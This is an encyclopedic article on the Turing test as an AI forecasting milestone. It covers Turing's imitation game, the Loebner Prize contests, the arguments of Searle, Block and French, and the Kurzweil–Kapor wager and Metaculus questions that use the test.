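# The Turing test as a milestone in AI forecasting

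## Turing's 1950 imitation game and the Loebner Prize

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can pass for a human in typed conversation. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of the digital computer, proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game". An interrogator exchanges written messages with hidden parties, whom Turing called witnesses, and tries to tell the human from the machine. Turing proposed the game to replace the question of whether machines can think, and in the same article he forecast how well computers would play it by the end of the century. Philosophers have since debated whether the test is a good criterion of intelligence, programmers have competed at it for money, and forecasters have used it to mark AI progress.

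### The game and its purpose

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, first described a game for three people. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y, tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Her best strategy is probably to tell the truth, but insisting that she is the woman does little good because the man can type the same thing. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

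Jack Copeland, a philosopher who introduced a 2004 reprint of Turing's article, points out that the success rate of the man who pretends to be a woman in Turing's game is the baseline for the machine that replaces him. If men fool interrogators in 40 games out of 100, for example, a machine does well if it also fools them in about 40. Later versions nearly always leave out gender. In what researchers now call a three-party test, the interrogator questions one human and one machine and must say which is the human. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine. Random guessing would produce a win rate of 50%, and *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that this is also the most a perfect imitator should score, because a machine that seems more human than the humans is no longer imitating them.

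Turing disliked the question "Can machines think?" because, if the meanings of "machine" and "think" depend on how people commonly use the words, the way to answer it is an opinion poll, which he called absurd. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (Gonçalves, 2024) quotes an Oxford English Dictionary entry of the period that contrasted a machine with "a being having life, consciousness and will". By that definition, a thinking machine is a contradiction in terms, and someone who had attended a 1949 Manchester seminar with Turing cited the entry against him.

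The typed channel (Turing suggested a teleprinter) hides the witnesses' voices and separates physical from intellectual abilities. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. The test relies on conversation, which can cover almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, which the witness declines, and the sum of 34957 and 70764, which the witness gives as 105621 after about thirty seconds. The correct answer is 105721. To win the game, a machine has to be slow and fallible at arithmetic, or at least appear to be.

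Turing admitted that the imitation game is hard on machines. A man pretending to be a computer would be given away by his arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think in a way very unlike a man. Turing answered only that this need not worry us if some machine does play the game well. Failing the game is therefore weak evidence that a machine cannot think. Copeland concludes that Turing cannot have been defining thinking, although many writers say he was. Turing offered a "criterion" that is arguably sufficient for thinking but certainly not necessary.

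### Fifty years or a hundred

Much later confusion comes from conflating Turing's criterion with his forecast. The criterion is that the interrogator goes wrong as often with the machine as with a human impostor. The forecast was less demanding. Turing wrote that in about fifty years, computers would play well enough that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. An interrogator who could not tell machine from human would be right half the time, so a machine could meet the forecast and still be identified more often than not. Turing expected these computers to have a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits, some 6,000 times that of the Manchester computer of his day.

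Turing also predicted that by the end of the century one would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves reads this as a restatement of the same belief in plain words, and takes the whole game to be a thought experiment rather than a plan for a laboratory experiment. Turing's description of some of his arguments as "recitations tending to produce belief" gives this reading some support. But he also wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his view would come from waiting for the end of the century and then doing the experiment, which suggests he expected somebody to try.

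Turing gave a much longer estimate in January 1952, in a discussion recorded for BBC radio with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. He said it would be "at least 100 years", or 2052 at the earliest, before a machine stood any chance with "no questions barred" (Newman's phrase). Diane Proudfoot's IEEE Spectrum article, *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, draws on the surviving script.

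Proudfoot takes this to refute the common belief that Turing predicted a pass around the year 2000. That seems right as far as the criterion goes, because three wins in ten falls short of it. But the 1950 and 1952 estimates are still hard to reconcile fully, because Turing had barred no questions in 1950 either, and "any chance" sounds like a lower standard than 30%. He may have had a longer or more searching interrogation in mind in 1952, or he may have grown more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that the article's bad reception was making him "excessively cautious".

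### What Turing left open

Turing's 1950 article doesn't set out a protocol for the test. Gonçalves counts four pairings of players in it (man and woman, machine and woman, machine and machine, machine and man) and notes that Turing never said how many interrogators a sound result would need. The five minutes and the 70% are part of Turing's forecast only. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* therefore treats the length of the conversation and the pass mark as adjustable, and adds that decent evidence would require a reasonably large number of trials.

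Turing was a little more definite about the interrogators. They should be "average" people, and in 1952 he added that they should not be experts on machines. This makes the game easier for the machine. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) explains the choice as a half-serious challenge to critics who felt sure of human superiority, since nothing would rebut them better than an ordinary person failing to spot the machine. The interrogator does know that one witness is a machine, which separates the test from stories about programs that fool people who had no reason to doubt them.

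Turing also changed the format in 1952. *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952), a published transcript, describes a test in which a jury replaces the lone interrogator and judges one witness at a time, and the machine must fool a considerable proportion of the jurors. This is a two-party test, in which an interrogator questions a single witness and decides whether it is human or machine. When there are two witnesses, even a gullible interrogator has to reject one of them, which fixes chance at 50%. With a single witness, the same interrogator can call everybody human, which raises the machine's score however poorly it imitates a person. A two-party result therefore means little without knowing how often the same interrogators recognised real humans.

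Turing's remarks also leave unclear how far a programmer may cheat. In the broadcast he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", which Proudfoot takes to include posing as a foreigner who knows little of the local culture. Yet Gonçalves quotes a lecture of about 1951 in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it grows into a form its makers had planned. Gonçalves infers that a valid player cannot have been specially prepared for the game, and that nobody has ever staged a real Turing test. The two remarks are compatible if Turing would have let a machine bluff when it had learned to converse from experience, but would not have counted a machine that only bluffed. The contests that followed did not distinguish between these two kinds of machine.

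### ELIZA, PARRY and the contest of 1991

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that looks for a keyword in the user's sentence, then either answers with a stock phrase or turns the sentence into a question with the pronouns switched. It has no representation of what the words mean. People still believed it understood them, and researchers now call this tendency to attribute a mind to a simple program the ELIZA effect.

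The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby followed with PARRY, a program that simulated a paranoid patient. In a controlled trial in 1972, psychiatrists read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients and did no better than chance at telling them apart. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) gives the usual explanation, which is that evasions and non sequiturs are expected of a paranoid patient, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Weizenbaum parodied the trial with a model of an autistic patient that never responded, and he pointed out that it ran on a typewriter with no computer attached.

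The Loebner Prize was the first standing attempt to run Turing's test. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, agreed in 1990 with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts to fund a yearly contest. He pledged a gold medal and $100,000 for the first program whose responses nobody could tell from a human's. The first contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The philosopher Daniel Dennett chaired the contest's committee, and Weizenbaum was a member.

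The committee knew that no program stood a chance in the unrestricted game, so it narrowed the game. Each witness, human or machine, kept to a single topic. The judges, as the contest called its interrogators, had to stay on that topic and avoid "trickery or guile". Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist who served as one of the referees, recalls them debating whether a judge could properly ask if there were many marmosets in Washington. (In the Washington zoo, perhaps.)

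On the day of the contest, rented equipment failed, two of the four human witnesses had to drop out, and each conversation shrank from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Ten judges, whom the committee had found through a newspaper job advertisement, ranked the eight remaining witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between the machines and the people. On average, they ranked both humans above all six programs, but five judges put the winning program, Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist, on the human side of the line. The judges got eight of their sixty verdicts on the programs wrong. Three also mistook one of the humans, Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions on Shakespeare, for a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much.

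Weintraub had chosen "whimsical conversation" as his topic, so whenever his program ignored a question or produced nonsense, it could pass as whimsy. Shieber considers this the same dodge as PARRY's paranoia. At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how a judge could have unmasked the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then repeating a question several times, but the rules forbade both.

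### Bronze, silver and gold

The organisers kept the topic limits until 1995. At the 1992 contest, referees moved about the room to monitor the conversations (Education Week, 1993), and several judges again mistook a program for a person. By 1998 the contest had three levels of award, which Powers describes in *The Total Turing Test and the Loebner Prize*.

| Medal | Prize money | What a program had to do | Winners |
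|---|---|---|---|
| Bronze | $2,000 in 1998, $4,000 in 2011 | Be the most human-like entry of the year | One every year |
| Silver | $25,000 | Fool half the judges in typed conversation | None |
| Gold | $100,000 | Succeed in a version with sound and images as well | None |

Loebner described the annual bronze medal winner as the best of that year's entries, "irrespective of how good it is in an absolute sense", so the medal was no evidence of quality. The gold medal's audio-visual condition caused more trouble. Powers presents it as Loebner's response to critics who found the typed test too shallow, and proposes a version of show-and-tell in which each witness receives an object and talks about it. In an email to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Loebner (2001) said that Turing had meant the test to be more general than people recognised. Loebner had argued unsuccessfully for including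 robotics too, and set the audio-visual condition himself after the whole prize committee resigned.

The silver medal came closest to Turing's game, and writers of forecasting questions about general AI have since adopted its standard. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* reconstructs the contest's late format from the 2018 rules. Four judges, four programs and four humans took part in four 25-minute rounds, and in each round a judge questioned one program and one human side by side. To win silver, a program had to fool half the judges. One judge's account, Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*, puts the threshold at three judges out of four. Half is more likely to be right, since the 2018 rules, the International Herald Tribune (2001) and TechNewsWorld's report on the 2008 contest all give that figure.

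Four judges is a very small panel. If each gives one independent verdict, a program that nobody could tell from a human would fool each judge with probability one half, and would win the silver medal only about 69% of the time. A program at the level of Turing's forecast, with a 30% chance of fooling each judge, would win it about 35% of the time. A single silver medal would have been weak evidence for either kind of machine.

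In practice the statistics were never used. No program fooled a single judge at the 2011 contest, the organisers recorded in the University of Exeter's *Loebner Prize* (2011). A junior panel from a local grammar school, with only ten minutes per program, also spotted the machine every time. In 2008, when conversations lasted only five minutes, the program Elbot convinced a quarter of the judges. TechNewsWorld reported that Elbot had come very close to passing the Turing test, for which it needed 30%, a figure from Turing's forecast that had come to be used as a pass mark.

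Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze medal five times, complained that the contest rewarded programs for hiding what they know. Someone who asks for the population of Norway expects a person to say "no idea", so an exact answer gives the machine away. Judges had likewise mistaken Cynthia Clay, a human participant, for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare. Mitsuku won the last contest, in September 2019, according to Swansea University's *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X* (2019). By then the organisers had dropped the panel of judges and made the event part of a public festival. They did not hold another contest.

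### Bigger springs

Shieber based his case against the prize on a general argument that technology prizes work when their purpose is clear and the task lies just beyond what engineers can already do. His model was the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which the industrialist Henry Kremer founded in 1959, when the underlying science was well understood, and which a team won in 1977. He contrasted it with an imaginary flight prize founded in 1492, with a contest that had to produce a winner every year. The first winner has big springs on his shoes. Nobody has time to invent the wing before the next contest, so everyone else builds bigger springs, and 25 years later the head of the committee announces that the field has made little progress.

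Robert Epstein, who organised the 1991 contest, had said that AI had made little progress since ELIZA. Shieber replied that there had been plenty of progress, but not of a kind that a yearly conversation contest could measure. These contests reward "cheap tricks", such as evasive answers and random typing errors. Narrowing the topics did not help, because a program that talks about one subject still has to do everything that makes conversation hard. Shieber would have preferred a prize for promising research, modelled on the Nobel.

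Loebner answered in the same journal. He argued that a dependable yearly award left entrants free to pursue long-term goals, because there would always be another contest, and that the weakness of the early winners would tempt better programmers to enter. He added that a serious attempt to fly with the springs might have taught people about stress and strain much sooner. Loebner (2003) later asked his critics how the contest differed from the exercise Turing described, now that the "horrible rule" restricting conversation had gone.

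The question was fair by then, and it undercuts part of Shieber's complaint. His complaint about incentives held up better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the entrants aimed only at the annual minor prize and that unsubtle questioning exposed all of their programs. The machines that passed well-controlled versions of the test, from 2025 on, were general-purpose language models developed independently of the contest.

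### Eugene Goostman

The best-known earlier claim of a pass came from a separate event at the Royal Society in London in 2014, where a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 33% of the judges that it was human. Headlines announced that a computer had passed the Turing test, but few researchers agreed. OpenMind's *The Future of Human-Machine Communications* still describes the event as the occasion "when a machine first passed".

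Their first reason was that the claim depended on a threshold of 30%, a number from Turing's forecast, at which interrogators are still right most of the time. The trial was also too small to establish that the program had reached even that threshold. If ten judges out of thirty are fooled, for instance, the program's true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 19% and 51%. Nor was the result new. PC Therapist had fooled half its judges in 1991, and the chatbot Cleverbot fooled more than half at a demonstration in 2011.

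Goostman posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges could attribute bad English to his being foreign and ignorance to his age. Turing's 1952 remarks seem to permit this disguise, but it weakens the evidence, because a judge who makes allowances for a child writing in a second language is no longer testing the abilities that conversation was supposed to reveal. The program had done worse on plain questions. Three years earlier, its makers had entered it for the Loebner Prize at Exeter, where twelve staff and students compared written answers to twenty set questions, such as whether an ant or an anteater is larger. It came eighth of nine and missed the final.

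## Searle's Chinese room, Block's Blockhead and what passing would show

Eugene Goostman's 33% is easy to explain away, but a machine that passed long questioning by alert interrogators in repeated trials would be much harder to dismiss. Most of the philosophical argument is about a machine like that. Turing claimed only that passing was sufficient to show intelligence, not that every intelligent machine would pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an intelligent machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so would lose as soon as an interrogator asked whether it was a machine.

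### The case for judging by behaviour

The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing replied that we can't check this for other people either, since by Jefferson's standard the only way to be sure that somebody thinks is to be that person. In practice we assume that everyone thinks, and we ask questions when we suspect that someone has learned an answer by rote.

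Turing imagined an examiner asking a machine that had written a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests a winter's day, and the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep giving answers like these. He admitted that consciousness is mysterious but didn't think anyone had to solve the mystery before judging the machine.

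Daniel Dennett, who chaired the first Loebner contest's committee, defended the test in his 1985 essay *Can Machines Think?* by arguing that nothing could win an unrestricted imitation game without also being able to do indefinitely many other clearly intelligent things. The test is a quick probe for abilities that nobody has time to check one by one. Dennett compared it to a test for great cities, which asks whether a visitor on a randomly chosen day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a certain French fish dish for lunch. These things don't make a city great, but a city that offers all of them almost certainly offers much more. The test would mislead if a small town cheated by borrowing a Rembrandt and hiring an orchestra and a chef.

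Conversation is a good test because even simple sentences take a lot of knowledge to understand. Dennett borrowed an example from the computer scientist Terry Winograd. If a committee refuses a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence", "they" means the group. If the reason is "they feared violence", "they" means the committee. The grammar is the same in both cases, so the reader has to know something about committees and parades. An interrogator can ask such questions about any subject, so no programmer can prepare for each one individually.

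Dennett called the test "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" (quoted in Shieber, *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, 2007). In his foreword to *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2008), he wrote that Turing had meant it as a "conversation-stopper" and complained that philosophers instead went on arguing about imaginary counterexamples. Two of these, Searle's Chinese room and Block's Blockhead, have dominated the debate.

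### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, attacked what he called strong AI, the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. His example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt, and he storms out without paying. Readers aren't told whether he ate it, but they know that he didn't, and Schank's program could give the same answer using stored information about restaurants.

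Searle imagined doing the program's work by hand:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to the first batch by shape alone.
3. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which shapes to hand back in response to which.
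4. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he returns answers.
5. The rules are so good, and he becomes so practised, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

Searle is now doing everything the computer does, and he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He could answer questions about English stories equally well, and he would understand those. He concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding, because a person could follow any program's rules without understanding anything.

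Searle had presented the example to AI researchers, and he labelled their replies by where he had heard them. The systems reply, from Berkeley, is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules, scratch paper and stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Some defenders say that a second, Chinese-speaking subsystem would then exist in his head. Searle replies that the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He says that anyone who insists both must understand because both pass the Turing test is assuming the point at issue.

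Searle reasons that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him can. This doesn't follow, because a part can have abilities that the whole lacks. A lecture hall, for example, can contain a Chinese speaker without itself understanding Chinese. The man's ignorance therefore doesn't prove that the subsystem fails to understand, though Searle is right that passing the test doesn't prove that it does.

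The robot reply, from Yale, is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that its symbols connect to the world. Searle points out that this concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols he receives come from the camera and some he sends out move the legs. He doesn't know this, and understands no more than before. He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that the program should simulate a Chinese speaker's neurons, by having the man in the room operate valves in a vast network of water pipes. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards people as machines, but he thinks that understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, or of something with equivalent powers, and that a program alone can't supply them.

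Another reply from Yale repeats Turing's answer to Jefferson, that we judge other people by their behaviour and so should judge computers the same way. Searle says this confuses how we know that someone understands with what understanding is. He accepts that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit a robot with mental states if it behaved just like a person and we knew nothing more about it, but he would stop doing so if he learned that it ran on a formal program.

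Searle's argument concerns understanding, and he places no limit on performance. His thought experiment requires the room's answers to be as good as a native speaker's. He remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. That is true of rain, and simulated pain may not be real pain either, but simulating a calculation gives the same result as doing it. Likewise, if the room answers a question correctly, the person outside has the correct answer.

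### Block's machine

Shieber thinks that Searle's argument rests on an article of faith, and that the strongest argument against the test is one the philosopher Ned Block made in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block first removed the human interrogator, because people are gullible, as ELIZA's success had shown, and might also reject an intelligent machine whose style seemed odd. He instead considered a more generous definition, by which a machine has conversational intelligence if it can reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then described a machine that meets this definition and has, in his words, "the intelligence of a toaster".

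In Block's thought experiment, a very large team lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and keeps those in which one party's replies are all sensible. To keep the personality consistent, the team might use the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. A machine stores the conversations they keep. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. It produces every reply this way. Later writers named the machine Blockhead. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had already sketched the same idea in 1956.

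If Blockhead makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius until someone notices the method. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a view he calls psychologism. This view doesn't require machines to think as humans do, and Block is happy to call Martians intelligent even if their minds work quite differently. He says a machine identical to Blockhead that arose by cosmic accident would be just as stupid, because its processing would be just as simple, so the problem isn't only that the programmers did the thinking.

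### Too big for the universe

Nobody could build Blockhead, because its list of conversations would be too long to store. Shannon estimated that English carries about one bit of information per character, since most letters are easy to guess from the ones before. Each extra character therefore roughly doubles the number of plausible conversations, so a conversation of 1,000 characters, or about 200 words, has some 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰¹) variants. A common estimate of the information capacity of the observable universe is 10¹²⁰ bits, so the list wouldn't fit even at one bit per conversation. Storing a single reply to each remark would save space, because only the interrogator's half of the conversation would multiply the possibilities, but the remaining 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 10¹⁵⁰) conversations would still be too many.

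Shieber used such figures to defend the test. A short list might happen to contain the right conversations for one test, so he first needed a way to reason from a few tests to a general ability. If an interrogator picks lines of questioning at random, and a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible ones, its chance of doing well on at least 75 out of 100 is about 1 in 500. Its chance of doing well on 750 out of 1,000 is about 1 in 10²⁷. A good score is therefore very strong evidence that the machine can handle most questions it hasn't been asked. To do that from memory, it would need an enormous list, which would be too large to store physically once conversations passed a certain length.

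| Store | Capacity in bits | Conversation length at which the list outgrows it | Speaking time at 200 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion numbers of 16 bits each | 1.6 × 10¹³ | About 44 characters | 3 seconds |
| Observable universe, common estimate | 10¹²⁰ | About 400 characters | 24 seconds |
| Observable universe, Shieber's most generous estimate | 10²⁰⁰ | About 660 characters | 40 seconds |
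| A store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times larger still | 10¹²⁰⁰ | About 4,000 characters | 4 minutes |

A machine that keeps passing unrestricted tests of a minute or more is therefore almost certainly not a Blockhead. Shieber claims only this. He accepts that Blockhead is logically possible and that some other argument against the test might succeed.

Block had already answered the objection about size. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single possible counterexample refutes such a claim even if nobody could ever build it. He also speculated that matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, in which case the tapes might fit inside a head. Shieber replies that the physical limit holds however finely matter divides. Both can be right on the main point, because Block shows that intelligence is not the same thing as the ability to converse sensibly, while Shieber shows that in our universe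 this ability is still excellent evidence against mere memorisation.

Block also proposed a machine that matters more in practice, a hybrid that combines a fairly small store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. A machine that only has to do as well as most people doesn't need a sensible reply to everything, because people misread questions, get bored and ramble. Shieber's calculation doesn't rule out the hybrid, because it applies only to machines that rely on a complete list.

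### Is a language model a Blockhead?

A language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of human writing and stores what it learns in numbers called weights. A trillion 16-bit weights could hold a complete list of conversations only up to about 44 characters, or nine words, long. In any longer conversation, the model must be working out its replies from something far more compact than a list. Block said that his machine lacked the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and he guessed that this richness involved abstract principles of learning and problem-solving. If a model has extracted such principles from its text, it is not a Blockhead.

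The argument that it is one, or close to one, starts from Block's hybrid. People wrote the text that the model learned from, so its clever pun may still be somebody else's pun with a few words changed. Being compact doesn't guarantee intelligence in Block's view either. He imagined a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the paths of all the particles in that person's body. It stores no conversations, and he still thought it arguably unintelligent. (He later told Shieber that a similar claim, about a computer simulating someone's psychology, went too far.)

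The arithmetic rules out the charge if it is taken literally. Whether a model's processing is rich enough is a separate question, and if Block is right, someone has to examine how the model works to settle it, because conversation alone isn't enough. Longer and more varied tests make the hybrid less plausible, because an interrogator has more chances to exhaust its tricks.

### French's seagulls

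The psychologist Robert French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepted that any machine that passed would be intelligent, but objected that the test was too hard. He imagined a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide that a machine counts as flying only if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats all fail. The philosophers have a test for flying like a Nordic seagull, and French thought Turing had likewise produced a test for thinking like a human.

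French argued that an interrogator could always catch the machine by asking about associations that people form without noticing. For example, the interrogator could ask witnesses to rate, from 0 to 10, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal and "Flugly" as a name for a child's teddy bear. Most English speakers find the first awful and the second rather sweet, perhaps because "Flugly" recalls "snugly" and "cuddly" as well as "ugly". The interrogator polls a group of people the day before the test, then picks as human the witness whose answers are closer to the group's average. French argued that such associations come from a lifetime in a human body. He thought enough questions would expose even a person with eyes on their knees, because that person would experience bicycles and crowded corridors differently.

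French repeated the claim in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000). Turney (2001) replied that a computer with no body could handle these questions using statistics from a very large collection of text. The later success of language models supports Turney, since they learn human associations largely from writing, although French's polling method is a harder test than ordinary interrogators set. Either way, French's point about failure still holds, because a machine that gives odd ratings to names for teddy bears may still reason very well.

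### If only capability matters

A forecaster who cares only about what machines can do may set Searle's argument aside, since the room performs perfectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Chalmers allowed for such ability without a mind when he speculated in 2020 that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 "suggests a potential mindless path to artificial general intelligence". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual tasks. The forecaster can also ignore the full-sized Blockhead, because it will never exist.

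French's argument does matter to this forecaster, because machines could take over a great deal of intellectual work while interrogators were still catching them on trivia. The first pass might then come long after the abilities the forecaster wanted to predict. French also complained that the test doesn't recognise degrees of intelligence. A forecaster who looks only at whether machines pass would learn little from their progress before the first pass.

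Block's hybrid creates the opposite risk, that a machine passes early but can do little else. Forecasters need Dennett's inference from conversation to other abilities, but it is weakest when programmers aim at the test itself. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an AI built to track rats across a city. If that AI unexpectedly passed a Turing test, it would be strong evidence of general intelligence. A system designed to pass is more like students who have spent every day on 18th-century France, number theory and Mozart's operas because those are the exam topics. They clearly have some ability, but their marks are poor evidence of an all-round education.

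## Bets, forecasting questions and expert surveys that use the test

People who bet on the Turing test have tended to require long interviews, because these leave a machine less room for tricks. In the best-known bet, made in 2002, Mitchell Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, predicted that no computer would pass by 2029. The inventor and author Ray Kurzweil bet that one would.

### Kurzweil against Kapor

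The wager was the first on Long Bets, a website for public bets run by the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that encourages long-term thinking. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (*Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002).

In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor (2002) called the test "a very broad canvas", because a judge can ask about art, science, personal history or relationships, and about the links between them. He could imagine a computer getting a perfect score on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, since that mostly requires remembering facts. He thought fooling a determined judge would be harder, because a computer has no body, senses or feelings, and so no human experience to talk about. Kurzweil expected machines to learn by reading, but Kapor replied that most of what people know about physical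 and emotional life is tacit, so nobody writes it down.

Kurzweil argued from exponential trends. He estimated that the brain performs about 20 million billion operations a second (100 billion neurons, each with 1,000 connections working 200 times a second) and expected ordinary silicon chips to match this before 2020. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. Within 20 to 25 years, he thought, scanners the size of blood cells could travel through the capillaries and observe the connections between neurons up close. Once a machine had mastered basic language, it could read all human literature and millions of websites.

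Language models have since learned to converse mostly from text, the route that Kapor thought would fail. Brain scans contributed very little to their development.

Kurzweil also claimed that no set of tricks would get a machine through a properly designed test without fully human intelligence. He went further in his *Response to Mitchell Kapor's "Why I Think I Will Win"* (2002), arguing that a machine would need to surpass human intelligence to pass, because inventing a life story and keeping it consistent is harder than remembering a real one. If he is right, the first pass would come too late to mark the arrival of human-level AI, as French's argument also implies.

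### The rules of the wager

Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out the rules. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil or his nominee, Kapor or his, and a third member whom the other two choose. The committee appoints three judges and three human witnesses, who must be strangers to the judges. Each trial then works as follows:

1. Each judge interviews the computer and the three humans by text message for two hours apiece, which makes eight hours per judge and 24 in all.
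2. All four candidates try to seem human, and all of them may lie about their lives.
3. Each judge labels each candidate human or machine. The computer has to fool at least two of the three judges.
4. Each judge also ranks the candidates from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank has to be at least as high as that of two of the three humans.

The computer must meet both conditions, and the ranking is usually the harder one. If the judges couldn't tell the candidates apart, ranked them at random, and each labelled only their lowest-ranked candidate a machine, the computer would fool at least two judges about 84% of the time. But it would pass the ranking, and so the whole trial, only about 56% of the time.

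A session has at least three trials, and the rules don't state how many the computer must pass, so the committee will have to decide. In a three-trial session, a perfect imitator would have about a 92% chance of success if it had to pass at least one trial, and about an 18% chance if it had to pass all three.

The rules' definition of a human may also prove awkward. They count a person as human only if no machine intelligence has enhanced that person's intelligence, even externally, for example through the use of an external computer. Read literally, this excludes anybody who uses a chatbot at work, though Kurzweil and Kapor can agree to change rules that turn out to be unfair or unworkable.

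Any committee member can call a session early, but has to find the money and supply the computer. The last session is due in 2029. When news outlets reported in 2014 that Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test, Kurzweil posted a transcript to show how poor its answers were. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reported that Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims.

Forecasters disagree about who will win. Barnett (2020) wrote a question about the wager, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, for Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In October 2025, the combined forecast of 525 users was an 85% chance of a pass. A month later, the chance on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, was 52%, according to the related questions listed beside its *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029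 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* counts only the test that the Long Now Foundation arranges, so Kurzweil could lose because nobody entered a suitable machine.

### Three questions on Metaculus

The Metaculus questions about general AI that journalists quote most often both include a Turing test, but the tests differ a good deal.

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked when a single system, rather than separate programs for each task, would meet four conditions that are easy for a typical college graduate. It must reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner silver medal. It must also resolve ambiguous pronouns like the one in Winograd's sentence about the parade permit, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

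The question about "general AI" sets conditions that some humans, though not necessarily most, could meet. Its Turing test lasts two hours and is adversarial, meaning that judges try hard to expose the machine. Participants can exchange images and audio as well as text. The system must also assemble a model car from instructions and do well on tests of expert knowledge and programming. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies this question's wording.

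Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) keeps only the conversation. The judges and human witnesses must all be experts on current AI and how it fails, and they share the task of making the AI lose. Turing had wanted judges who were not experts on machines.

| Bet or question | Conversation | Judges | Standard for a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Kapor wager | Two hours per candidate, text | Three people, no expertise required | Fool two of three judges, and rank level with or above two of three humans |
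| Weakly general AI | Loebner silver format (25 minutes in 2018), text | "Reasonably well informed", in the site administrators' reading | Fool half the judges |
| General AI | Two hours, with text, images and audio | People who try to unmask the machine | Pass "reliably" |
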